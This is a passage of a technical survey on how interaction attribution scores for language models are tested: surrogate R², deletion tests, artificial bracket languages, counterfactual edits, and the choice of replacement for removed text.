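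The tenfold saving comes from the sentiment and captioning tasks, where ProxySPEX matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the runs. The saving in computing time was smaller, about threefold and fivefold, because fitting the trees also takes time.

### What an additive surrogate already explains

A high R² alone is not evidence of interaction. Suppose the output is 1 when sentences A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, and each mask keeps each sentence with probability 1/2. The best additive surrogate is then −1/4 + 1/2 × (A present) + 1/2 × (B present).

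| Kept | Model output | Additive prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean output (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| A only | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| B only | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Both | 1 | 3/4 | 1/16 | 9/16 |
| Sum | | | 4/16 | 12/16 |

R² is therefore 1 − 4/12 = 2/3, so a surrogate without interactions explains two thirds of the variance in the output of a model that depends only on the combination of the two sentences. Its R² is the same when either sentence is enough, and higher when other sentences add independent effects.

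The Fourier form gives this result more directly. Under uniform masks the terms are uncorrelated, so each non-constant term contributes its squared coefficient to the variance. In the "both needed" case, the two single terms and the pair term each contribute 1/16, so the single terms account for two-thirds of the variance. For an answer that needs k sentences, the 2^k − 1 non-constant terms are equal in size, and an additive surrogate has an R² of k/(2^k − 1). For three sentences, R² is 0.43, or 0.86 if the surrogate also includes pairs.

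This also explains why the developers of SPEX emphasise the gain over additive methods. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) presents their general argument, that a model's behaviour rarely comes from isolated components, so an explanation has to capture the influential interactions. If an additive surrogate fits the same masks as well as possible, the remaining variance can only come from interactions, and any further gain measures how much of it the surrogate has captured. In the two-sentence example the gain is 1/3, which is exactly the share due to the pair. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, accept the gain of about 20% as evidence that SPEX describes the model accurately. (Yu is also an author of both SPEX papers.)

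The argument holds for the output as a whole. On the short HotpotQA inputs, the additive R² of 0.38 is lower than the 0.43 for a pure three-sentence requirement, so Llama's outputs under these masks were far from additive. But redundancy and synergy produce the same gain, so the gain doesn't show whether the model needed several sentences together or could use any one of them.

The gain is also weak evidence about any particular pair. Suppose the outputs for a document have a standard deviation of 0.25 over random masks, and the contrast for two sentences averages 0.20. The pair's coefficient is 0.05, so it accounts for 0.05²/0.25², or 4%, of the variance. A surrogate could leave out this pair, or misestimate its coefficient, and lose only a few points of R². A claim about two named sentences therefore still needs a separate test of their contrast, because the gain shows only that the surrogate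 is generally trustworthy.

### Masks that remove half the input

Masks drawn uniformly at random remove about half the text. With 100 sentences, 96% of masks keep between 40 and 60 of them, and the chance that a mask removes ten or fewer is less than one in 10¹⁶. A test with 10,000 masks will therefore almost never include a small deletion, even though readers often want to know whether the answer would change without one particular sentence.

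In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) fit single and pairwise scores using masks that keep each part of the input with a chosen probability p. They tested the method on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. Scores fitted with p = 0.7 identified important parts better when less than half of the input was missing, and scores fitted with p = 0.3 did better when more than half was missing. The researchers prefer masks that keep more of the input, partly because heavily masked images and captions no longer resemble normal inputs.

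The density also changes how much R² can show about interactions. By the same calculation as before, an additive model has an R² of 2p/(1 + p) when both sentences are needed and 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) when either is enough.

| Chance of keeping each sentence | Additive R², both needed | Additive R², either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

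With light deletions, most masks that remove anything from the pair remove only one sentence. If the answer needs both sentences, removing either one destroys it, and an additive surrogate predicts this well. It fails mainly when both are missing, which happens in 1% of masks at p = 0.9. If either sentence is enough, the answer is lost only when both are deleted, which an additive surrogate can't predict. Lighter masks therefore make the test more relevant to the full text, but leave a gain of at most 0.05 when the answer needs both sentences. Testing a surrogate at several densities, each time alongside an additive one fitted to the same masks, would show which deletions it can predict and help to distinguish redundancy from synergy.

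One case study by Kang and colleagues tests a small deletion. They altered the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many of the words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever could cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. The increase agrees with the scores, but it doesn't specifically confirm an interaction, because the main evidence was the scores for single words.

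### Removing the parts that a surrogate selects

The removal test is closer to ordinary use. It uses the surrogate to pick the r parts that, deleted together from the full input, should change the output most. It then deletes them and measures the change as a share of the original output. The surrogate was fitted mostly to inputs with half of their parts missing, so for small r the test checks whether it also predicts well when little of the text is missing.

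Including interactions in a surrogate can improve the selection of sentences to delete. Suppose the output is 0.6 if sentence A or B is present, plus 0.2 if sentence C is. An additive surrogate fitted to uniform masks gives A and B 0.3 each and C 0.2. If only one sentence can be deleted, this surrogate selects A or B, and deleting either leaves the output unchanged. A surrogate that includes the redundancy between A and B selects C, and the output falls by 0.2. If two sentences can be deleted, both surrogates correctly select A and B. Finding the best set is harder with interactions because the sentences with the highest individual scores may not form the best set. Butler and colleagues solve this problem as an integer program, which stays manageable because the surrogate has few terms.

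For inputs of 32 to 63 parts, the sets that SPEX selected were more influential than those from every other method on DROP and HotpotQA, and about as influential as those from the pairwise methods on film reviews. On longer inputs, SPEX beat the additive methods. The sets that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than those that additive methods selected. At the budget in this comparison, SPEX beat LASSO only on the film reviews.

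These results are better evidence of practical value than R² alone, since they involve deletions that a user might make. But they don't show how the selected parts interact, and neither does the test that merged span pairs into a single set of tokens.

### Recovering HotpotQA's supporting sentences

Kang and colleagues used HotpotQA's annotated supporting sentences to check whether SPEX finds the right interactions. For the r groups with the largest scores, they calculated

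recovery = (1/r) × Σ (number of supporting sentences in the group / size of the group)

With r = 10, SPEX had a higher recovery rate than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf with groups of up to three, whatever the number of runs. It also reached nearly its best rate with relatively few runs.

The formula gives full marks to a single supporting sentence, because one out of one is 1. For a question with two supporting sentences, A and B, here is how some possible groups score:

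| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and an irrelevant sentence | 1/2 |
| A, B and an irrelevant sentence | 2/3 |

At r = 2, a purely additive explanation that lists A and then B gets a perfect score. At r = 10 it can't, because there are only two or three supporting sentences, so most of the score must come from larger groups. Even then, the measure ignores the sign of the interaction, so the pair A and B gets a full score whether the model needed both sentences or treated them as duplicates. The measure therefore tests whether high-scoring groups contain relevant text, not whether the model combined the sentences.

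Sanchez and Yu also object that the annotations are a flat set of supporting facts, while SPEX returns interactions between parts, so the two don't correspond directly. Agreement with human annotations is also evidence of plausibility, although here it shows that the search returned something other than noise.

In one example from the paper, a HotpotQA input had 128 sentences, and the highest-scoring of the 341,376 possible groups of three was exactly the three annotated sentences. That match is unlikely to be due to chance and suggests that the three sentences affected the output jointly. The next step would be to delete them from the full text, separately and in every combination.

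### Checking the scores against exact values

A surrogate can predict the output fairly well and still have inaccurate interaction scores. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Their successor, ProxySHAP, uses linearity to split each score in two:

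score for the model = score for the trees + score for (model − trees)

ProxySHAP calculates the first term exactly and estimates the second from the trees' errors on the sampled masks. It also extracts scores from deep trees faster, so it doesn't need to keep the trees shallow or discard small coefficients.

Thies and colleagues judged ProxySHAP mainly by how close its scores were to the exact Shapley or Banzhaf interactions. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Comparing scores with exact values is a stricter test of individual scores than R², because an error in one pair's score counts even if it barely affects the predictions. It tests whether the method calculates the chosen index correctly, but not whether that index answers the reader's question. Even when calculated exactly, the Shapley interaction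 score for two of the three reports would be 0.

The correction's sampling error grows with the number of parts and the size of the groups, and can make the scores worse. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1) for groups of up to k parts. On CLIP, with about 60 to 72 parts per input, the correction took roughly ten times as long and brought no improvement.

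Exact values are also hard to compute for long texts. The researchers could run every possible mask only for inputs of up to 25 parts, and the shortcuts they used for larger inputs apply to tree models and graph networks. For CLIP, they had to return to R² and deletion curves, and the same problem arises for a language model reading 100 sentences.

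## Testing interaction scores against known rules and realistic edits

Running more deletions does not fix some weaknesses of deletion tests. Suppose a method scores pairs of words by masking them, and the test of those scores also masks words. If the model behaves strangely on masked text, the scores and the test share the same error and still agree. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) point out in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* that masking part of a question often makes it nonsensical, so it is unclear how a model should respond.

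Deletion scores therefore need to be checked against an independent standard, which researchers have done in two ways. One is to train a model on a task with a known rule, so that they can predict which parts of the input should interact. The other is to edit a text while keeping it natural, then check whether the scores predict the model's new answer.

### Two small languages

Jumelet and Zuidema trained small neural networks to tell well-formed strings of symbols from corrupted ones. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training and test strings. The researchers assumed that a network this accurate must have learned the rule of the language, and that a faithful method should therefore give high scores to symbols that the rule connects.

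In the identity language, the first two symbols of a string are the same and the rest are random, so only the first two should interact. Changing one of these two symbols turns a well-formed string such as "aabcb" into a corrupted one such as "cabcb".

The other main language, Dyck-2, consists of strings of up to 20 correctly nested round and square brackets. Each corrupted string has one bracket changed to any other. In Dyck-2, each opening bracket should interact with the bracket that closes it.

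They measured success with the average relative rank. For each symbol, the measure ranks the symbol's interactions from weakest (0) to strongest (1) and records the rank of the correct partner. It then averages these ranks. Here is an example for the string "[()]" with invented scores:

| Bracket | Scores with the others, strongest first | Correct partner | Relative rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4th: 0.60, 2nd: 0.20, 3rd: 0.10 | 4th | 1 |
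| 2nd | 1st: 0.20, 3rd: 0.15, 4th: 0.05 | 3rd | 0.5 |
| 3rd | 4th: 0.30, 2nd: 0.15, 1st: 0.10 | 2nd | 0.5 |
| 4th | 1st: 0.60, 3rd: 0.30, 2nd: 0.05 | 1st | 1 |

The average is 0.75. Random scores would get about 0.5.

### The same method at chance and at perfection

The methods included group ablation, Archipelago, the two Shapley indices and integrated Hessians, which apply integrated gradients twice to measure how one symbol affects another's attribution. Jumelet and Zuidema combined each method with several replacements for removed symbols. These are the results for the identity language, where the replacement was a vector of zeros or symbols from other strings:

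| Method | From corrupted strings | From well-formed strings | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Group ablation | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Archipelago | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Both Shapley indices succeed with real symbols because the interaction contrast is largest for the correct pair, the first two symbols. The language has three symbols, so a random replacement for one of the first two matches the other about a third of the time. If the replacements come from a well-formed string, the two replacements always match, and the contrast is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. If they come from a corrupted string, they never match, and the contrast is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 0 = 1/3. In both cases, the contrast between one of these symbols and any later symbol is 0.

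A zero vector gives no such guarantee. The network never saw one in training, so its perfect accuracy doesn't determine how it responds.

The changes are larger in the bracket language. This table adds two replacements. One samples symbols that fit the remaining brackets, and the other switches a bracket to the opposite type, so "(" becomes "[".

| Method | Zero vector | From well-formed strings | Sampled to fit | Opposite type |
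|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 0.916 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.250 | – | 0.528 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 0.921 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.876 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.723 | – | 0.837 |

Changing what replaces the removed symbols takes the Shapley interaction index from near chance to perfect on the same network. On a third language, of palindromes, the index scored 0.472 with zero vectors and 1.000 with symbols from well-formed strings. A claim that one of these methods is faithful therefore means little unless it specifies the replacement.

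Swapping bracket types works so well because of how it treats matching pairs:

| Brackets swapped in "[()]" | Result | Well-formed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | "(()]" | No |
| 4th | "[())" | No |
| 1st and 4th (a matching pair) | "(())" | Yes |
| 1st and 2nd (not a pair) | "([)]" | No |

Swapping one bracket makes the string invalid, but swapping both brackets of a matching pair keeps it valid. The contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for the matching pair and 1 for the other pairs.

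Group ablation's perfect score is harder to explain. Its formula scores a pair by the joint drop in output, which is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for any other, so matching brackets should rank last. The published ranking seems to list the smallest drop as the strongest interaction. Under a test that gives higher scores to larger joint drops, as comprehensiveness does, the same runs would have led to the opposite conclusion.

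The swap also requires knowing the rule in advance, and Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge that it has no obvious equivalent in natural language. They consider sampled replacements more promising because these need only the training data. Sampling replacements to fit the remaining symbols worked better for brackets, but for palindromes, group ablation did better when sampling ignored those symbols (1.000 against 0.939).

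### Does perfect accuracy reveal the rule?

Jumelet and Zuidema argue that only the grammatical rules allow a network to solve the task completely. This is convincing for the identity language, because the label depends only on the first two symbols, which have just nine possible combinations.

A network could classify every string in the bracket dataset correctly just by counting the four symbols, without tracking nesting. This works because changing one bracket in a well-formed string always makes the number of "(" differ from the number of ")", or the number of "[" differ from the number of "]". Such a network would wrongly accept "([)]", but the corruption procedure never produces strings like this.

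The interaction scores are evidence that the network did more than count brackets. If it only counted, the first and third brackets in "(())" would pair as well as the first and fourth, because swapping the types of either pair keeps the counts equal. Such ties would make a perfect average rank very unlikely, so success on this test supports both the method and the assumption about the network. A low score could mean that the method failed or that the network followed another rule. Here, the low scores probably reflect the methods, because other methods recovered the nesting from the same network.

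Later experiments confirm this concern. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on simple artificial tasks. Several rules fitted the training distribution perfectly, and the models differed in which one they followed on new kinds of input. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) examined Transformers that generated nested brackets with at least 97% accuracy. Their attention patterns typically did not resemble a stack, the textbook method of closing the most recently opened bracket first. This finding is less damaging to interaction scores because they describe how the output depends on the input, not the steps in between.

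In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) repeats the assumption that a perfect model of a language cannot rely on spurious heuristics. The thesis also describes much richer artificial grammars, which approximate natural language but still generate data from a fully known source. Testing interaction scores on models of those grammars remains future work. Jumelet adds that the focus on feature interactions "may have been suboptimal", because methods that examine a model's components have advanced considerably since the study began in 2021.

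### From brackets to English sentences

To see whether the results carried over to natural language, Jumelet and Zuidema tested the methods on RoBERTa fine-tuned on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as linguistically acceptable or unacceptable. No one knows the exact rule this model follows, so they used each sentence's dependency parse instead, which links every word except the root to one other word, its head. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for example, the head of "sugar" is "mixed". They measured how highly each method ranked the interaction between a word and its head, using sentences of at most 14 tokens.

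The table compares these results with those for brackets. "Sampled" here means drawing all the removed symbols together, without regard to what remains.

| Method | Replacement | Brackets | English sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | Zero vector | 0.684 | 0.702 |
| Group ablation | Sampled | 0.938 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | Zero vector | 0.555 | 0.746 |
| Shapley interaction index | Sampled | 0.923 | 0.696 |
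| Shapley–Taylor index | Zero vector | 0.583 | 0.741 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | Sampled | 0.952 | 0.658 |

For all three methods, the replacement that did better on brackets did worse on English. The highest score, 0.757, came from group ablation with a padding token. Jumelet and Zuidema call this reversal the "attribution generalisation" problem, meaning that evidence that a method is faithful on a small, controlled task may not apply to a large model processing natural text.

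The paper suggests that the methods may behave differently on the larger model, or that they may work well but the model uses dependency structure less than expected. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Sentences with higher ranks had only slightly higher acceptability scores from the model (a correlation of 0.14), so the extracted structure explains little of those scores.

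The random score of 0.5 is also too weak a baseline for English, because words tend to be close to their heads. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", ranking partners only by nearness, with ties split evenly, gives an average relative rank of about 0.72. That is within the range of the better results in the table, although nearness would score differently on other sentences. Group ablation with a padding token scored 0.93 on this sentence, which Jumelet and Zuidema chose as an example of a high score.

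Nearby tokens interact more strongly whatever their grammatical relation. To control for this, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens et al., 2024; another title of the study of GPT-2 and BERT described earlier) compared only token pairs the same distance apart. In BERT, grammatically closer tokens still interacted more, but GPT-2 showed no comparably strong pattern. RoBERTa resembles BERT, so some of its alignment with dependency structure probably isn't due to distance. But the RoBERTa result may not extend to current language models, which, like GPT-2, predict the next token from the preceding ones.

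### Predicting answers to edited questions

Ye and colleagues checked explanations against the model's own behaviour on realistic edits instead of a known rule. In their opening example, a RoBERTa model correctly answers "yes" to a HotpotQA question about whether two films are both documentaries. Integrated gradients give high scores to the word "documentary" in each film's description, which suggests that the model compared the two. But when Ye and colleagues changed either or both of these words to "romance", the model still answered "yes".

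Their procedure turns this check into a test of attribution methods:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as "the model compares the two properties".
2. Edit the text to test the hypothesis, and record whether the answer changes.
3. Using only the explanation of the original, unedited input, calculate one number for the importance of the words to be edited.
4. Predict that the answer will change if this number is above a threshold.

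For single-token methods, the number is the sum of the edited words' scores. For pairwise methods, it is the sum of the scores of all pairs that include an edited word.

Ye and colleagues applied the procedure to three kinds of question. They edited the compared properties in 50 yes-or-no questions, and the model's answer changed at least once for 52% of them. For 50 questions that seem to require connecting two facts, they added misleading sentences. One of these questions was about the government position held by a woman, who was identified by a further clue. Adding a sentence about Hillary Clinton serving as secretary of state changed the model's answer, so the model apparently did not use the clue. For 276 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, they used existing misleading sentences.

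### Attribution through attention links

Ye and colleagues also introduced a pairwise method, layer-wise attention attribution. It adapts an earlier method that scores the link from one token to another as

link score = a × average of ∂F/∂a as α goes from 0 to 1

Here a is the attention weight of the link and F is the model's output. The earlier method multiplies all the attention weights by α, which rises from 0 to 1. But each layer's weights normally depend on the layers below, so scaling every layer together creates combinations of weights that the model would never compute. The layer-wise version scales one layer at a time and lets the model compute the others as usual. It then sums each token pair's scores over all heads and layers.

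The table shows each method's area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance, in per cent, that the method's score correctly ranks a random question whose answer changed relative to a random one whose answer didn't, so guessing gives 50.

| Method | Scores | Yes-or-no | Two facts | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | – | 49.8 | 65.9 | 57.8 |
| LIME | Tokens | 73.6 | 71.4 | 68.3 |
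| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | Tokens | 70.5 | 75.0 | 68.3 |
| Integrated gradients | Tokens | 75.2 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| Archipelago | Pairs | 53.2 | 57.5 | 56.2 |
| Attention attribution | Pairs | 63.6 | 79.1 | 72.5 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | Pairs | 87.9 | 81.7 | 72.1 |

On yes-or-no questions, the layer-wise method predicted 42 of 50 outcomes correctly (84%), compared with 36 (72%) for the best token methods. On the other two sets, its lead was only about two percentage points. Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same questions, which inflates every method's accuracy. The model's confidence, for example, reached 64% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions despite an AUC no better than guessing. The AUC is the safer comparison, and by that measure the layer-wise method's lead on yes-or-no questions was large and statistically significant.

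Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise scores suit reading comprehension better than token scores. Their results support this more strongly for their own method than for pairwise scores in general. Archipelago, the only method in the table that looks for non-additive effects, did worse than all three token methods on every set. Ye and colleagues suspect that it fails because it keeps only a few words of a long input. The attention methods measure how much information passes along a link, and a link can matter even when the contributions of its two tokens are additive.

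Step 3 discards the pairing, as the deletion test with equal numbers of tokens did, so a method could link "documentary" to the wrong word and still make the right prediction.

### What four versions of a text can show

In the yes-or-no test, Ye and colleagues treat any change of answer as confirmation that the model compares the two properties. But a model that read only the first film's description would also change its answer. The four versions of each text contain enough information to tell these models apart, because they provide the four runs needed for an interaction contrast, with an ordinary word as the replacement. In this table, 1 means that the model answers "yes":

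| Model | Original | First film edited | Second film edited | Both edited | Answer changes? | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | 0 |
| Reads only the first film | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Requires both documentaries | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | +1 |
| Checks whether the genres match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | +2 |

The last two models both use the two descriptions together, but the final edit shows that they apply different rules. Deleting the words would show this difference less clearly, because neither model has a definite answer for a text with no genre. The matching model has the same contrast as a pair of brackets whose types are both swapped, for the same reason.

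Realistic edits have limits too. Ye and colleagues concede that some of their texts are implausible, such as a romance film about smoking. They also found that reordering the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, an effect the attribution methods could not indicate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that writing edits by hand is costly, so later researchers have generated them with language models.

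### Benchmarks with built-in interactions

RoBERTa and networks with 20 hidden units are now outdated, and scores from them are little help in choosing a method for a current language model. More recent benchmarks still use known answers.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand instead of training them, so the one rule each network follows is known for certain. They paired these networks with artificial data. In some networks, one input changes the weight of another. Others output "true" only when all their inputs are true (AND), or when at least one is (OR).

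The benchmark's correct scores are still open to doubt. The benchmark tests methods that score single features, so Lee and colleagues had to decide how to divide each interaction between its members. Suppose a network multiplies an input x by 1 when a switch is off and by 3 when it is on. With x = 2 and the switch on, the output is 6. The benchmark's correct score for x is the drop in output when x is set to 0, which is 6. Its correct score for the switch is the switch's effect once x is already 0, which is 0. Shapley values would give x a score of 4 and the switch 2. The benchmark would count this as an error, even though both answers divide the same output of 6.

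The AND and OR networks show the same limit of single scores as the bridge example. When all inputs are true, the benchmark's correct answer is an equal share for every input in both networks, so a method can match it without distinguishing synergy from redundancy.

XAI-Units also includes a language model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to respond with a single fixed token whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". A faithful method should give most of the credit to that word. Both versions they trained responded correctly to the trigger 100% of the time, but the more aggressively trained one solved only 8.0% of mathematics problems, compared with 49.8% for the original model.

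Deleting one token at a time gave the trigger a score of 1.000 in the aggressively trained version but only 0.078 in the other. Shapley values gave 0.669 and 0.057, and integrated gradients did worst on both versions. The low scores may be accurate, because the rest of the prompt can still influence the output when one word always triggers a response. Single deletions directly measure how much the output changes, so a score of 0.078 means that removing other words also had sizeable effects.

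With one trigger word, there is also no interaction to find. A model trained to respond only when two separate words are both present would have a known synergy, and one trained to respond to either word would have a known redundancy.

Baniecki and colleagues come closer to a known interaction by using a Transformer of only 760 parameters that adds and subtracts whole numbers from −9 to 9. They trained it to recognise a mask token and predict the average result over the masked part's possible values. Unlike the earlier networks' response to zero vectors, its response to missing input is therefore something it was trained to produce. For "3 − 5", it should output −2 with everything present and 3 if the sign, the second number or both are missing. The contrast between the sign and the 5 is −2 − 3 − 3 + 3 = −5. This contrast would be the same with the 3 masked, so a method has one exact value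 to recover. However, Baniecki and colleagues use the model as an illustration, not a benchmark.

### Tests on larger language models

For larger language models, most recent checks use weaker standards or examine something other than pairs of text spans. Baniecki and colleagues applied their directional scores to Gemma 3 and measured how many human-labelled interacting pairs, such as a negation and the word it modifies, the scores recovered. This again measures plausibility, and the researchers call this part a qualitative showcase and say that a rigorous comparison would also need faithfulness measurements. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second-order information to score single tokens, and it builds an evaluation set from words that two other language models both marked as relevant, so the labels don't show which words the tested model used.

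*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) tests its scores against a firmer standard, but those scores measure interactions between components of the model. They predicted the effects of ablating components in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and they recovered circuits, sets of components that earlier research had identified as carrying out particular tasks. Comparing scores with known circuits is a large-scale version of checking against a known rule, although the knowledge comes from earlier interpretability work rather than the design of the task.

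*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) extends tests with edited text to models that generate text one token at a time, but covers only classification and leaves question answering to future work. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate pairs of texts from an explicit causal model. They change one concept, such as a person's gender or experience, work out what else should change as a result, and have a language model write the new text. Comparing five models' responses to the two versions gives a reference value for the concept's effect. Existing explanation methods left "substantial headroom" for improvement. The benchmark evaluates explanations based on concepts, not on pairs of phrases.

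*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests written explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model in this group of papers. Another language model reads an explanation and predicts how the original model will behave on changed inputs. Across five predictors, the models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions compared with the transcript alone. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations contained specific predictions that were often wrong.

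## How the replacement for removed text and the output scale change the result

On the bracket language, changing only the replacement for removed text raised one interaction method's score from near chance to perfect. The researchers could tell which replacement worked because they knew the rule. Ordinary documents have no known rule to check against, so testers must choose a replacement on other grounds. They must also choose which model output to measure, such as the probability of an answer, its logarithm or the predicted label. Either choice can reverse the sign of an interaction contrast, making the same two sentences look synergistic in one test and redundant in another.

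### What each replacement tests

| Replacement | What the model receives | What the output then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text | The answer to a document that never contained the passage |
| Mask, padding or other filler token | A text with a visible gap | The answer when something is there but unreadable |
| Zero vector | A vector that matches no word | The network's response to an input that no text can produce |
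| Independently sampled words | Real words, chosen without regard to the rest | The answer when the passage is unrelated to the rest or contradicts it |
| Words sampled to fit the rest | A plausible text | The average answer over what the passage might have said |

Deleting text is the easiest method to interpret, but it moves the remaining tokens to new positions and can change how the text splits into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both problems by leaving the text in place and blocking the model's attention to the chosen tokens. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) delete whole sentences from the documents a model is using. They describe this as a design choice, since a placeholder would also have worked.

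Researchers have not agreed on what should replace removed text in tests of decoder models, which predict each token from the preceding ones. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens in Llama 3 and Qwen 3. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) sets token embeddings to zero in Llama and Mistral. None of these replacements is obviously neutral. An end-of-sequence token, for example, normally marks the end of a text.

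The two kinds of sampling can disagree even if the model handles every input sensibly. Suppose sentences A and B always give the same date, which is one of two equally common dates, and the model uses only B. The output is 1 if the model gives the original date.

| Sampling | Both kept | A only | B only | Neither | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| To fit the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

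When only A remains, sampling a replacement for B that fits A restores the date, so removing B has no effect. The resulting contrast of −0.5 correctly describes the documents, where A and B duplicate each other, but not the model, which never uses A. Independent sampling describes the model correctly. Jumelet and Zuidema describe a causal argument for it, in which removing a feature is an intervention that should break its link with the remaining features, so the replacement should not depend on them. The drawback is that half of the texts with one resampled sentence contain conflicting dates, which the model may never have encountered.

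### Inputs unlike the training data

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that unfamiliar inputs can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact images to 0.5% on the altered ones. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original classifier failed largely because it had never seen images like these.

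Hooker and colleagues conclude that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the altered input was unfamiliar to the model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this argument incomplete. They reply that for one trained model, the change in features clearly caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar, they argue, means asking about a different model trained on different data.

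Hase and colleagues' own objection is that factors other than the training data can largely determine a model's output on an unfamiliar input. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask token, which never appeared in this training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and other training settings. Suppose the model gives "superb" a positive probability of 0.95 in two training runs, but gives the lone mask 0.20 in the first and 0.70 in the second. The importance of "superb" is then 0.75 in the first run and 0.25 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word. Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned" because people expect an importance score to reflect what a model learned from data.

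### Why interaction scores are more exposed

The input with both spans removed is usually the strangest of the four in an interaction contrast, because it has lost the most text. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found that the distortion from missing input varied strongly with the share removed. They tested image and tabular models, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions. The distortion was also systematic. In one example, a classifier changed its diagnosis from "tumour" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of a brain scan, although the tumour was still visible.

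Let e₁ be the error that unfamiliarity adds to the output when one span is missing, and e₂ the error when both are missing. If the two single deletions have equal errors, the error in the contrast is

e₂ − 2e₁

An error proportional to the amount removed cancels out, because e₂ is then twice e₁, but an error that appears mainly after the joint deletion is added to the contrast. Suppose two sentences contribute independently, so that the correct outputs for the predicted label are 0.90 with both, 0.80 with either one and 0.70 with neither. The contrast is 0. If the text left by the joint deletion is so odd that the output falls to 0.55, the contrast becomes 0.90 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.55 = −0.15, and the sentences look redundant. If the odd text had raised the output above 0.70, the same sentences would have looked synergistic.

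Control pairs can reveal this error. If unrelated sentence pairs with the same lengths and similar single effects also have contrasts around −0.15, the replacement is a more likely cause of the contrast than a link between the two sentences under test.

### Retraining the model

Retraining on the altered inputs brings them into the training distribution, but the test then evaluates a different model from the original. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the removed features were probably informative to the original model too. The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall, because the new model may have learned to use a duplicate of the removed information that the original model didn't use. They suggest removing features in stages and looking for the sharp drop in accuracy that comes when the last duplicate is removed.

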